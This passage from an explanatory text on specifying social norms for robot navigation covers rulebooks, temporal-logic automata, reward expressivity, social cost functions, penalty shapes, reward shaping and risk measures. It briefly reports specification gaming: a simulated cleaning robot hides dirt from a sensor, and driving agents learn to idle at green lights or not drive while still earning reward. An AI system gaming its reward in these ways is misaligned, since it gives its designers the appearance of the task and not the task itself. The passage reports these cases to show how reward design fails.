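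There may also be no compliant route. If the queue stretches from wall to wall and the budget is zero, the robot can obey by stopping and waiting, as a polite person might. But if it is standing in front of a fire exit and another constraint forbids that, it will exceed at least one limit whatever it does. In training, the weight on a limit that the robot keeps exceeding grows with every update until travel time hardly counts. A planner with hard constraints finds no path. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, note that this easily happens to self-driving cars when the software includes braking and steering limits as well as safety rules. A hard constraint therefore suits a rule that no time saved could justify breaking, in places where the robot can nearly always comply, if only by stopping. The designer should still specify what the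 robot does when it can't.

### Rules ranked by priority

Engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy designed a method for these cases. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) don't rule out any outcome as infeasible, because a car that can't avoid every bad outcome still has to pick the least bad one.

A *rule* in their method is a violation metric, a function that gives each trajectory a number from 0 (full compliance) upwards. Much depends on how the metric treats a car that has to break the rule. If a speed rule gives 0 to a car that stays below 45 km/h and 1 to any other, a car that has exceeded the limit for a moment gains nothing by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. A queue rule could likewise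 count the seconds that the robot spends between people, which gives it a reason to clear the line quickly. (Metrics that change smoothly also make planning easier.)

A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a pre-order, which is a ranking that allows ties and also allows the designer to leave some pairs unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ is outranked by some rule that $x$ violates less. In symbols:

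$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Suppose the robot's rulebook has one rule against crossing queues and one against blocking the paving for blind passengers. The designer has ranked both above travel time but not against each other.

| Route | Crossings | Seconds on the paving | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
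| Through the queue | 1 | 0 | 10 s |
| Round, along the paving | 0 | 6 | 18 s |
| Round, by the far wall | 0 | 0 | 40 s |

The far-wall route is best because every other route, though faster, violates a rule that outranks travel time. It would still be best if it took 4,000 seconds, whereas with a penalty of 20 the robot abandoned it at 40 seconds.

If cleaners close off the far wall, neither remaining route is better than the other, because each violates a rule that the other obeys and no higher rule decides between them. The planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, and designers can remove it later by adding a priority. If the station's operator ranks the paving above the queue, the robot goes through the queue. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum, or add a new rule at the bottom. All three changes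 preserve every strict preference in the original rulebook, so a company can write one rulebook for all its stations and add local details at each.

Xiao and colleagues turn a ranking of this kind into driving commands. They require the designer to rank every pair of rules or declare them equal. The software first searches for commands that satisfy all the rules. If it finds none, it relaxes rules according to their priority and tries again. It adds the size of each relaxation to the cost so that the car breaks the relaxed rules as little as possible. If a pedestrian steps into the lane, the car might drop below the minimum speed or leave its lane rather than risk a collision.

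Under a strict ranking, a tiny gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose the top rule measures how close the robot comes to people. Two routes will almost never tie exactly, so the lower rules will rarely matter, and the robot may spend ten minutes gaining a millimetre of clearance. The designer can prevent this by setting the violation to zero beyond a comfortable distance. Every trip through a busy hall also carries some risk of a collision, and if the top rule counts that risk, the robot will do best never to set out. The designer would have to treat risks below some threshold as zero, which brings back a hard limit. Ranking works best for a handful of rules whose order the public can agree on, with room for ordinary trade-offs at the bottom.

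### Rules with memory

So far the robot could tell from the current scene whether it was breaking a rule. Other norms depend on the past, such as the exception that lets the robot cross a queue after a passenger waves it through. Once the passenger lowers their hand, the scene looks just as it did before the wave.

Arnold and colleagues show why an ordinary reward function is not enough for such norms. Their example works like a shuttle that runs between two ends through a single middle state and must leave the middle on the opposite side from where it entered. The correct action in the middle depends on where the shuttle came from, which the state doesn't record. For any reward function defined on these three states, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state gets the highest possible score. Any such policy breaks the norm. For example, a shuttle that always goes right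 from the middle breaks it whenever it arrives from the right. So no reward function on these states can make obeying the norm the only way to get the highest score.

The repair is to add the missing fact to the state. *Temporal logic* gives designers a precise language for this, with operators such as "always" ($\Box$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$). The rule about waving becomes:

$$(\neg\text{cross} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{wave}) \;\lor\; \Box\,\neg\text{cross}$$

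This means the robot either waits for someone to wave before crossing or never crosses. Software can translate any formula of this type into an *automaton*, a small machine that moves between states as events happen. The automaton for this formula has three states. It starts in "no wave yet", moves to "waved through" if someone waves, and moves to "breach" if the robot crosses first. The designer adds the automaton's state to the robot's own state so that an ordinary reward or penalty can depend on it.

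De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use this method to let an outside authority impose rules on an agent that someone else has built. The name comes from a Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do. The bolt has its own sensors and pays the agent a reward $r_i$ whenever the events so far satisfy a formula $\varphi_i$. It also tells the agent which state each automaton is in. In one of their examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the bolt requires exactly one of each per guest and no alcohol for minors. The robot can't see anyone's age or keep track of who has had what, but the bolt can. Earlier work had proved that a problem with such history-based rewards is equivalent to an ordinary one whose states combine the original state with the state of every automaton:

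$$S' = Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_m \times S$$

Here $Q_i$ is the set of states of the automaton for $\varphi_i$. Standard learning algorithms therefore still work.

However, memory makes the learning problem larger. To track whether each of 20 guests has had a drink and a snack, the agent must distinguish at least $4^{20}$ combinations, or about a trillion. Arnold and colleagues point out that an agent that had to obey every conceivable norm would need its whole history in its state. It would never be in the same state twice, so it could hardly learn from experience. The agent can also still trade the bolt's rewards against the reward for its task, and it will ignore the bolt's rewards if they are comparatively small. The designer therefore has to decide separately what the agent should remember and how firmly the rule should bind it.

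Memory also lets the designer write duties that begin only after a breach, which philosophers call *contrary-to-duty obligations*. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order. A robot that has pushed through a queue should likewise apologise and get out of the way. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which trains agents by punishing violations, notes that its method may fail to capture these duties and describes them as a harder problem than conflicts between norms.

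The automaton for the wave rule already has a "breach" state, and the designer can attach such a duty to it. Suppose crossing costs 20, an apology takes 3 seconds, and finishing the trip without apologising after a breach costs another 10. If the way round takes 40 seconds, the robot crosses and apologises for a total of 33, since crossing without an apology would cost 40. Penalising a missing apology is safer than rewarding a given one, because a robot that earns more from apologising than it loses by crossing could gain from breaking the rule. A well-trained robot may rarely break the main rule, so ordinary test runs reveal little about what it does after a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* addresses this by forcing the agent into the breach and checking its obligations from there.

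### What a single reward cannot express

Researchers know fairly precisely which rules a single reward number per step can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that for each kind of description, some tasks have no matching Markov reward. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever of the four directions the agent picks.

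Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose the robot supplies two ticket counters, A and B, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and fairness requires it to serve each counter first once a day. The acceptable policies are AB and BA, and the unacceptable ones are AA and BB. Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the morning rewards for serving A or B first, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the afternoon rewards. Then:

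$$(m_A + n_B) + (m_B + n_A) = (m_A + n_A) + (m_B + n_B)$$

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Adding "who went first this morning" to the state solves this problem because the afternoon reward can then depend on it.

The designer could also avoid the problem by rewarding only AB. The robot would then obey the norm every day, but it would give every morning to counter A. The theorem therefore matters most to a designer who wants to permit several kinds of behaviour without favouring one.

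Abel and colleagues found that these failures also occur in randomly generated cases. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete description of a finite environment, which nobody has for a railway station. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, so a company may need different rewards in different stations even if the norm is the same.

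The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising expected total reward can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that, under their interpretation of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can capture a designer's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

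| Condition | What it requires | A rule for the robot that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | A rulebook that doesn't rank the queue against the paving |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | None of the rules in this section |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better | A budget for the average number of crossings |
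| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A total ban on crossing |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Permission to cross only after a wave |

This example explains the independence row. Suppose the budget is an average of half a crossing per trip. Going round (18 seconds, no crossings) is better than going through (10 seconds, one crossing), because going through exceeds the budget. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip and always goes round on heads. If it also goes round on tails, it averages 18 seconds and no crossings. If it goes through on tails, it averages 14 seconds and half a crossing, which is faster and within budget. Going through on tails is now the better option, so the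 preference has reversed, which violates independence.

A total ban breaks the continuity axiom because it makes any gamble with a chance of crossing, however small, worse than the 40-second detour. Bowling and colleagues discuss similar examples for constrained decision processes, so hard limits do express something that a single reward can't.

The last condition concerns memory. It is equivalent to writing the value of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ as:

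$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If crossing is better than going round after one first step, it can't be worse after a different first step, because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative. The wave rule requires this reversal. As with the ticket counters, the designer can allow the reversal by recording the wave in the state. Preferences that meet only the first four conditions still have a matching reward, but it may depend on the whole history.

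Completeness raises a more philosophical problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up the idea that some goals can't be compared or measured on a common scale. A designer who can't say how a blind passenger's path compares with a queue's order must still compare them to finish the reward function, whereas a rulebook allows the designer to leave the question open.

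Norms also differ from goals in that they usually limit behaviour without picking out one best policy. The robot satisfies the queue norm equally well by going left, going right, waiting or asking to pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several components can capture any set of acceptable deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. For the ticket counters, one component could count how often A went first and another how often B did. A policy would be acceptable if both totals were at least 1, which allows AB and BA but rules out AA and BB.

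Several researchers therefore keep the norms out of the reward that defines the task. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does so on the grounds that rewards are good at expressing tasks such as finishing quickly but have many pitfalls when they must balance obligations and permissions. Arnold and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise its reward only over the actions that best satisfy its norms. The robot would first rule out the routes that break the queue norm and then take the fastest of the rest. That route will often be at the limit of what the norm permits, such as passing the last person in line at exactly the minimum distance, so the designer should set the minimum at a distance people are comfortable with.

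## Shaping the cost so that it changes smoothly

The simplest way to turn a minimum distance into a cost is a step function, which is 0 if the robot stays at least 1.2 m from a person and 1 if it comes closer. Suppose the planned path passes 0.6 m from the last person in line. Moving it out to 0.7 m or in to 0.5 m leaves the cost at 1. Many planners improve a path by calculating how small changes would affect the cost and then moving the path in whichever direction lowers it. With a step, small changes have no effect unless the path is right at the 1.2 m line, so these planners have no direction in which to move it. A step also gives a path at 1.21 m the same cost as one at 3 m, although a slight steering error at 1.21 m would break the norm.

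Algorithms that learn by trial and error don't need a slope, because they can compare the totals of different practice runs. But if the robot comes too close in nearly every early run, those runs all get the same penalty, and comparing them doesn't show which was better. A gradual cost lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from a bad intrusion.

*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) adds a weighted social cost to the robot's own cost, just as the crossing penalty was added to travel time. It leaves the social cost abstract because researchers are still working out what it should contain.

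### Personal space around one person

Most designers start with personal space and replace the edge of the circle with a slope, usually a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian. If $d$ is the robot's distance from a person and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve, the cost is:

$$g(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.6$ m, the cost is 0.61 at a distance of 0.6 m, 0.14 at 1.2 m and 0.01 at 1.8 m. A robot at 0.6 m can now lower its cost by moving even slightly farther away.

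Designers often use distances from the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into zones. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses Hall's figures of about 0.5 m for intimate space, 1.2 m for personal space and 3.7 m for social space. An operator can adjust the radius between these values, because an agent that kept the distance suited to a quiet care home would obstruct a busy concourse.

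People who are walking need more room in front than behind. Mateus, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation*, use a stretched Gaussian from Kirby's doctoral thesis on social robot navigation. If the robot is $x$ metres ahead of the person and $y$ metres to the side, then:

$$g(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)$$

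The width $\sigma_x$ has one value in front of the person and a smaller one behind. Mateus and colleagues set the front width to the person's speed in metres per second, with a minimum of 0.8. The side width is two-thirds of the front width, and the rear width is half of it. If these widths are standard deviations in metres, the cost for a robot 1 m from someone walking at 1 m/s is 0.61 in front, 0.32 at the side and 0.14 behind. For people standing still, the researchers use the round Gaussian, because the narrow rear of the stretched one would let the robot pass uncomfortably close behind them.

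Kirby's shape is still in use, for example in *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments* (2025). *SAP-CoPE* (2025) uses a similar model that also smooths the switch between front and rear, with a parameter that controls how sharp the change is. The widths have a weaker basis. Mateus and colleagues chose theirs from earlier work, the space available and their own intuition about comfort, and had to adjust them for a real room.

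### Queues and conversing groups

Personal space alone doesn't protect a queue. If two people in line stand 1.2 m apart, a robot that passes midway between them is 0.6 m from each, which costs 0.61 with $\sigma = 0.6$. If they stand 2.4 m apart, the cost falls to 0.14, although the robot still cuts through the queue. (These figures take the higher of the two people's costs at each point, as Mateus and colleagues do. Adding the costs would double them.)

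The designer can attach a cost to the line itself. If $\ell$ is the robot's distance from the nearest straight line between two neighbours in the queue, the cost $\exp(-\ell^2/2\sigma^2)$ forms a ridge along the queue. The ridge has height 1 however wide the gaps between neighbours are.

Conversing groups need something similar, because the middle of a circle of people may be far from all of them. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023) places a Gaussian over the whole group, sets its radius to the members' average distance from the centre, and merges it with their personal spaces. Mateus and colleagues protect someone watching television with a circle of constant cost between the viewer and the screen. The cost jumps at the circle's edge, but their planner doesn't need a slope because it searches a grid for the lowest-cost route.

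*Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) uses a neural network to mark queues and groups on the robot's cost map. In one simulation, the robot's goal was at the front of a queue. Without these costs, the robot cut the queue and drove between people who were talking. When the costs were added, it went to the back of the queue and moved up as the queue advanced.

A planner that follows slopes can still get stuck when the ridge is smooth. If its current path crosses the middle of a long queue, moving the crossing point half a metre along the queue doesn't change the cost, because the ridge is the same height there. The slope therefore doesn't lead the path towards the end of the queue, and the planner has to consider a path that already goes round. Schaible and colleagues' planner is more likely to do so because it generates many candidate paths at once.

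### One planner's cost, term by term

Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Crowd*, built a planner that predicts the next 2 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds and chooses new speed and steering commands 20 times a second. It adds up four groups of costs:

$$J = J_{\text{obs}} + J_{\text{goal}} + J_{\text{dyn}} + J_{\text{soc}}$$

The obstacle cost $J_{\text{obs}}$ comes from a grid of 5 cm cells. The cost would otherwise jump from one cell to the next, so the planner blends the 16 surrounding cells into a smooth surface. The goal cost $J_{\text{goal}}$ keeps the robot near its planned path and draws it towards the destination. The motion cost $J_{\text{dyn}}$ penalises departures from a desired speed and sudden changes between commands.

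The social cost $J_{\text{soc}}$ has these terms, which the planner weights and adds up over the predicted steps:

| Term | Main formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Proxemics | $\beta\exp(-d^2/d_0^2)$ for each person | Coming close |
| Social work | Squared social force on each person | Making people brake or swerve |
| Heading | $\exp(-d^2/d_s^2)$ times a penalty on direction | Driving at the nearest person or in the same direction as them |
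| Crossing | $\exp(-d^2/d_s^2)$ times $v\sin^2\Delta$, plus a steering penalty | Crossing someone's path fast, or turning in front of them instead of behind |

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $\Delta$ is the angle between its heading and the person's, and $d_0$ and $d_s$ set how quickly the costs fade with distance.

The social-work term uses the social force model, which treats pedestrians as if forces pulled them towards their goals and pushed them away from each other. The planner uses the same model to predict how people will respond to the robot. Without the social-work term, the planner could reduce the proxemics cost by driving at someone it predicts will step back. The term adds a cost for that person's reaction.

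The heading term uses the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, a smooth replacement for a penalty that switches on at zero. Its input is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the person. With the standard formula, the penalty falls gradually from 1.31 when the robot heads straight at someone to 0.31 when it heads directly away, so it never reaches zero. The cost can still jump from one plan to the next, because the two direction terms apply only to the person who is nearest when the plan begins, and that person keeps changing as the robot drives along a queue. The planner has no queue term, so the station's designer would have to add one.

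Trepella and colleagues ran each planner 30 times in each of nine simulated scenarios:

| Planner | Success rate | Time to goal | Average closest distance to a person | Social work per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social costs or crowd model | 87% | 16.6 s | 1.10 m | 12.27 |
| Full version | 98% | 18.5 s | 1.24 m | 10.70 |

The robot took about 2 seconds longer and gained 14 cm of clearance. In a crowded open space, the researchers added the social terms in stages and found that the direction terms brought the largest improvement, so distance alone would have poorly represented what the robot should avoid. No real people took part, and the social-work scores are less informative because the planner directly minimises the quantity they measure.

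### Quadratic and linear penalties

A weighted penalty may leave some of the breach in place, depending on its shape. Suppose that each metre of distance $d$ that the robot keeps from a person costs it 2 in extra travel, and the norm requires 1.2 m. With a quadratic penalty, the total cost is:

$$C(d) = 2d + w\,\max(0,\; 1.2 - d)^2$$

Below 1.2 m, the slope of this cost is $2 - 2w(1.2 - d)$. Setting it to zero gives the best distance:

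$$d^* = 1.2 - \frac{1}{w}$$

The robot keeps 1.1 m away if $w = 10$ and 1.19 m if $w = 100$. No finite weight gets it to 1.2 m, because a quadratic penalty is almost flat near the limit. Coming a centimetre too close adds very little penalty but still saves 0.02 in travel.

The designer could set the limit at 1.3 m with $w = 10$, and the robot would settle at 1.2 m. But this margin works only for one travel cost. If the travel cost rises to 4 per metre, the shortfall doubles to 0.2 m and the robot passes at 1.1 m. A very large weight is also a problem, because the slope changes so fast that the planner has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting.

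A linear penalty, $k\,\max(0,\, 1.2 - d)$, removes the breach completely if $k$ is greater than 2. The penalty for each centimetre inside the limit is then greater than the saving, so the best distance is exactly 1.2 m. If $k$ is less than 2, the robot comes as close as its other limits allow.

A linear penalty has a corner at 1.2 m. With $k = 10$, the slope of the cost is −8 just inside the limit and +2 just outside. Suppose a simple planner changes the distance by 0.05 times the slope, in the direction that lowers the cost. Starting at 1.25 m, it moves to 1.15 m, overshoots to 1.55 m, returns through 1.45 and 1.35 m to 1.25 m, and repeats this cycle forever.

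A Gaussian avoids the corner but has no threshold. With $\sigma = 0.6$ and a weight of 1, its steepest slope is about 1, which is too small to offset a travel cost of 2 per metre at any distance. With a weight of 10, the robot settles at about 1.47 m. A designer who wants it to settle at 1.2 m has to find the right weight by calculation or trial, and find it again if the travel cost changes.

Schaible and colleagues' planner treats clearance as a constraint but lets a plan fall short by a slack variable $\xi \ge 0$, with a penalty of $\rho_1\xi + \rho_2\xi^2$. The linear term can remove small breaches if $\rho_1$ is high enough, and the quadratic term penalizes large ones increasingly heavily. Because the slack is a separate variable, the cost function has no corner for the solver to handle. The solver can also start from a plan that breaks the limit, which a strict constraint might not allow.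 The software then checks the finished plan and brings the robot to a controlled stop if the slack is too large.

### Guiding a learner without changing the goal

A cost can also change too abruptly over time. A robot that receives a reward only on delivery may wander for many practice runs before it gets one. Designers therefore use *reward shaping*, which gives extra rewards for steps that seem to lead in the right direction.

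Plausible hints can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose the designer wants the robot to keep well away from queues and adds a reward of 3 for every metre it moves away from one. The robot travels at 1 m/s and receives a penalty of 1 per second. If it moves a metre towards the queue, it loses 1, and if it then moves a metre back, it gains 3 − 1 = 2. Each cycle earns a net reward of 1, so the robot scores best by moving back and forth and never delivering the parcel.

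Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a trajectory that runs from $s_1$ to $s_T$:

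$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the trip, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. That term depends only on where the robot started, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the task never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

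The shuffling robot no longer profits under this rule. Let the potential be 3 times its distance from the queue, with no discounting. Moving a metre closer now costs an extra 3, which cancels the 3 for moving away, and each cycle loses the 2 seconds it takes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless.)

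The guarantee also means that shaping can't supply a missing norm. In the station hall, the route through the queue had a return of −10 and the route round it had −18. If the robot starts 5 m from the queue, shaping subtracts 15 from both, giving −25 and −33, and the robot still learns to go through. The penalty for crossing has to be in the original reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potentials have the same effect on learning as better starting estimates of how much each action will earn. They give the learner a head start towards whatever behaviour earns the most under the original reward, even if that behaviour is wrong. In Osei's *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning robot had safe shaping of this kind and still learned to hide dirt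 from a sensor without disposing of any.

### Simple and heavily shaped driving rewards

Driving researchers often use many hints. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these hints help, starting with the reward of Roach, an earlier driving agent. That reward adds up terms for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules calculate the desired values at every moment.

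Some agents trained on this reward learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. In the simulator, lights were red for long periods and green only briefly, so a car that waited through a green light soon earned the full speed reward again. In many training runs, the agents eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached one.

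Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with one main reward, the percentage of the route completed in each step:

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

Here $\text{RC}_t$ is that percentage. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 if the car obeys a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A collision or other major infraction ends the run, and $T$ is an extra penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights. A route has only 100 points of progress, so the car can't earn rewards forever by waiting.

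The researchers trained agents with each reward on mini-batches of two sizes. A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over before it adjusts the policy. The scores below combine route completion with deductions for infractions, averaged over five training runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily shaped (Roach) | 34 | 2 |
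| Simple (CaRL) | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped with small mini-batches. With large ones, the agent trained with the hints got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes, which still earned rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small batches add random variation that can help the agent escape such policies. Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. The agent trained with the simple reward improved its score from 31 to 64 when training increased from 10 million to 300 million steps, with mini-batches of 16,384. A hand-written planner still scored higher, at 73, but it received information about the test scenarios that no real car would have.

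So a designer who can run many simulations may do better with a plain reward and abrupt penalties, while one with little data may need the hints. The multiplying factors need care because they reduce only the reward for progress made during a breach. If the delivery robot's route is 10 m long and it spends 1 m of it crossing a queue at a factor of 0.5, it loses only 5 of its 100 points. Jaeger and colleagues note that a designer can strengthen a soft penalty by applying it for several more steps.

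They also had no human data on comfort in their simulator. They set wide limits on acceleration and similar quantities, and warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

### How people judge the motion

Researchers have begun to measure how pedestrians' comfort changes with their distance from a robot. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway five times each and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. A hidden operator steered the robot. Comfort rose sharply as the closest distance increased to around 0.5 m, then levelled off. It was highest when the robot passed 0.75 to 1 m to the side, but the link with sideways distance wasn't statistically significant, and an earlier study by Neggers and colleagues found that comfort kept rising with distance.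 Extra distance therefore seems to help most at very short range, which supports a cost that is steep close to the person and gentle further out.

Speed also affected comfort, which averaged 4.04 when the robot drove at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. A personal-space cost that accumulates per second favors faster passes, because a robot that passes a standing person at twice the speed spends half as long nearby and incurs half the cost. Multiplying the cost by speed only cancels this advantage, so the cost per second must grow faster than speed for a faster pass to have a higher total cost.

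Smoothness may matter even when the distance is the same. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), the better of two automatic planners and an operator driving at 1.4 m/s both passed people at about 1 m. The planner drove more slowly near people and left more time before a possible collision, yet participants found the operator's robot more comfortable and rated its movement as smoother (a median of 5 against 4). Participants gave both ratings straight after each encounter, so those who disliked an encounter may have marked it down on both. The researchers don't yet know which features of the motion make it feel smooth.

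The timing of an avoidance manoeuvre is easier to specify. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people met a remotely operated robot in a corridor. Abrupt avoidance at 2 m or 4 m made them feel less safe. They preferred the robot to move aside early, but 6 m still felt too close and some found 10 m confusing, so the researchers chose 8 m. A planner that looks only 2 seconds ahead would react too late to do this. A robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.34 m/s close 4.7 m in that time, so the planner accounts for the person's 1.2 m of personal space only when the two are about 6 m apart. To start moving aside at 8 m, it would have to look about 3 seconds ahead, however smooth its cost is.

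## Making the agent averse to risk

Even a planner that looks far enough ahead can't be sure what people will do. Someone at the end of the queue may step backwards just as the robot passes. The cost function may also be wrong, perhaps because the designer didn't foresee some situation. The robot can allow for unpredictable people by giving bad outcomes more weight under its existing cost function. If the cost function itself is in doubt, the robot has to consider others that the designer might have meant.

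### Measuring the risk of a bad outcome

Suppose the robot can get round the queue in two ways. Route A passes close behind the last person. Usually nothing happens, but on 5% of trips the person steps back and the robot bumps into them, which adds 40 to the total cost. Route B swings wide and always adds 3 for the extra time.

An agent that maximises expected return takes route A because its expected cost is $0.05 \times 40 = 2$, against 3 for the other route. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that passengers would be satisfied with a car that doesn't crash on average. Under some published driving rewards, maximising expected return permits a crash risk that few passengers would accept.

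Designers have several alternatives to the average. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold. A *worst-case* measure uses only the outcome with the highest cost. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For route A with $\alpha = 10\%$, the worst outcomes are the 5% of trips with a bump and another 5% without one, so the CVaR is $(5 \times 40 + 5 \times 0)/10 = 20$.

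| Measure | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | 3 | A |
| Chance of a bump, limited to 10% | 5%, allowed | 0%, allowed | A, which is cheaper on average |
| Worst case | 40 | 3 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20 | 3 | B |

The chance constraint doesn't account for how bad the bump is. If the bump's cost were 4,000, route A would still pass the 10% limit, although its CVaR would rise to 2,000. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, and unsuitable where the size of the harm varies. The worst case, by contrast, doesn't reflect how unlikely the harm is. They note that a car that had to avoid every possible crash would never leave the garage.

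The formal definition of CVaR uses the *value at risk*, $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, which is the lowest cost that the outcome exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Here $Z$ is the uncertain cost. When the share $\alpha$ is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. Route A's CVaR is $2/\alpha$ for any share of at least 5%, so the robot switches to route B once $\alpha$ falls below two-thirds.

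### What makes a risk measure sensible

To decide which measures are reasonable, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner pay a deposit to cover possible costs. They argue that the deposit should have six properties:

| Property | What it requires of the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot never costs less than another, whatever happens, its deposit is at least as high |
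| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of 5 adds exactly 5 |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | The deposit for two robots together is no higher than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, running both brings no discount |
| Law invariance | Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit |

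Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR have all six properties. A popular measure that adds the variance to the average has only law invariance. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem by comparing two controllers across four equally likely outcomes. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more and sometimes costs less, but a robot using this measure would choose the second, because the first controller's costs are more spread out and give it a higher score (3.75 against 3.44).

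Value at risk is not subadditive, which means that the value at risk of a pair can exceed the sum of the individual values. Suppose two robots each take route A and their bumps are independent. With $\alpha = 6\%$, each robot has a value at risk of 0, because a bump happens on only 5% of trips. The chance that at least one robot bumps someone is 9.75%, so the pair has a value at risk of 40. A company that checked each robot separately would miss this risk. Banking regulators had a related concern in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

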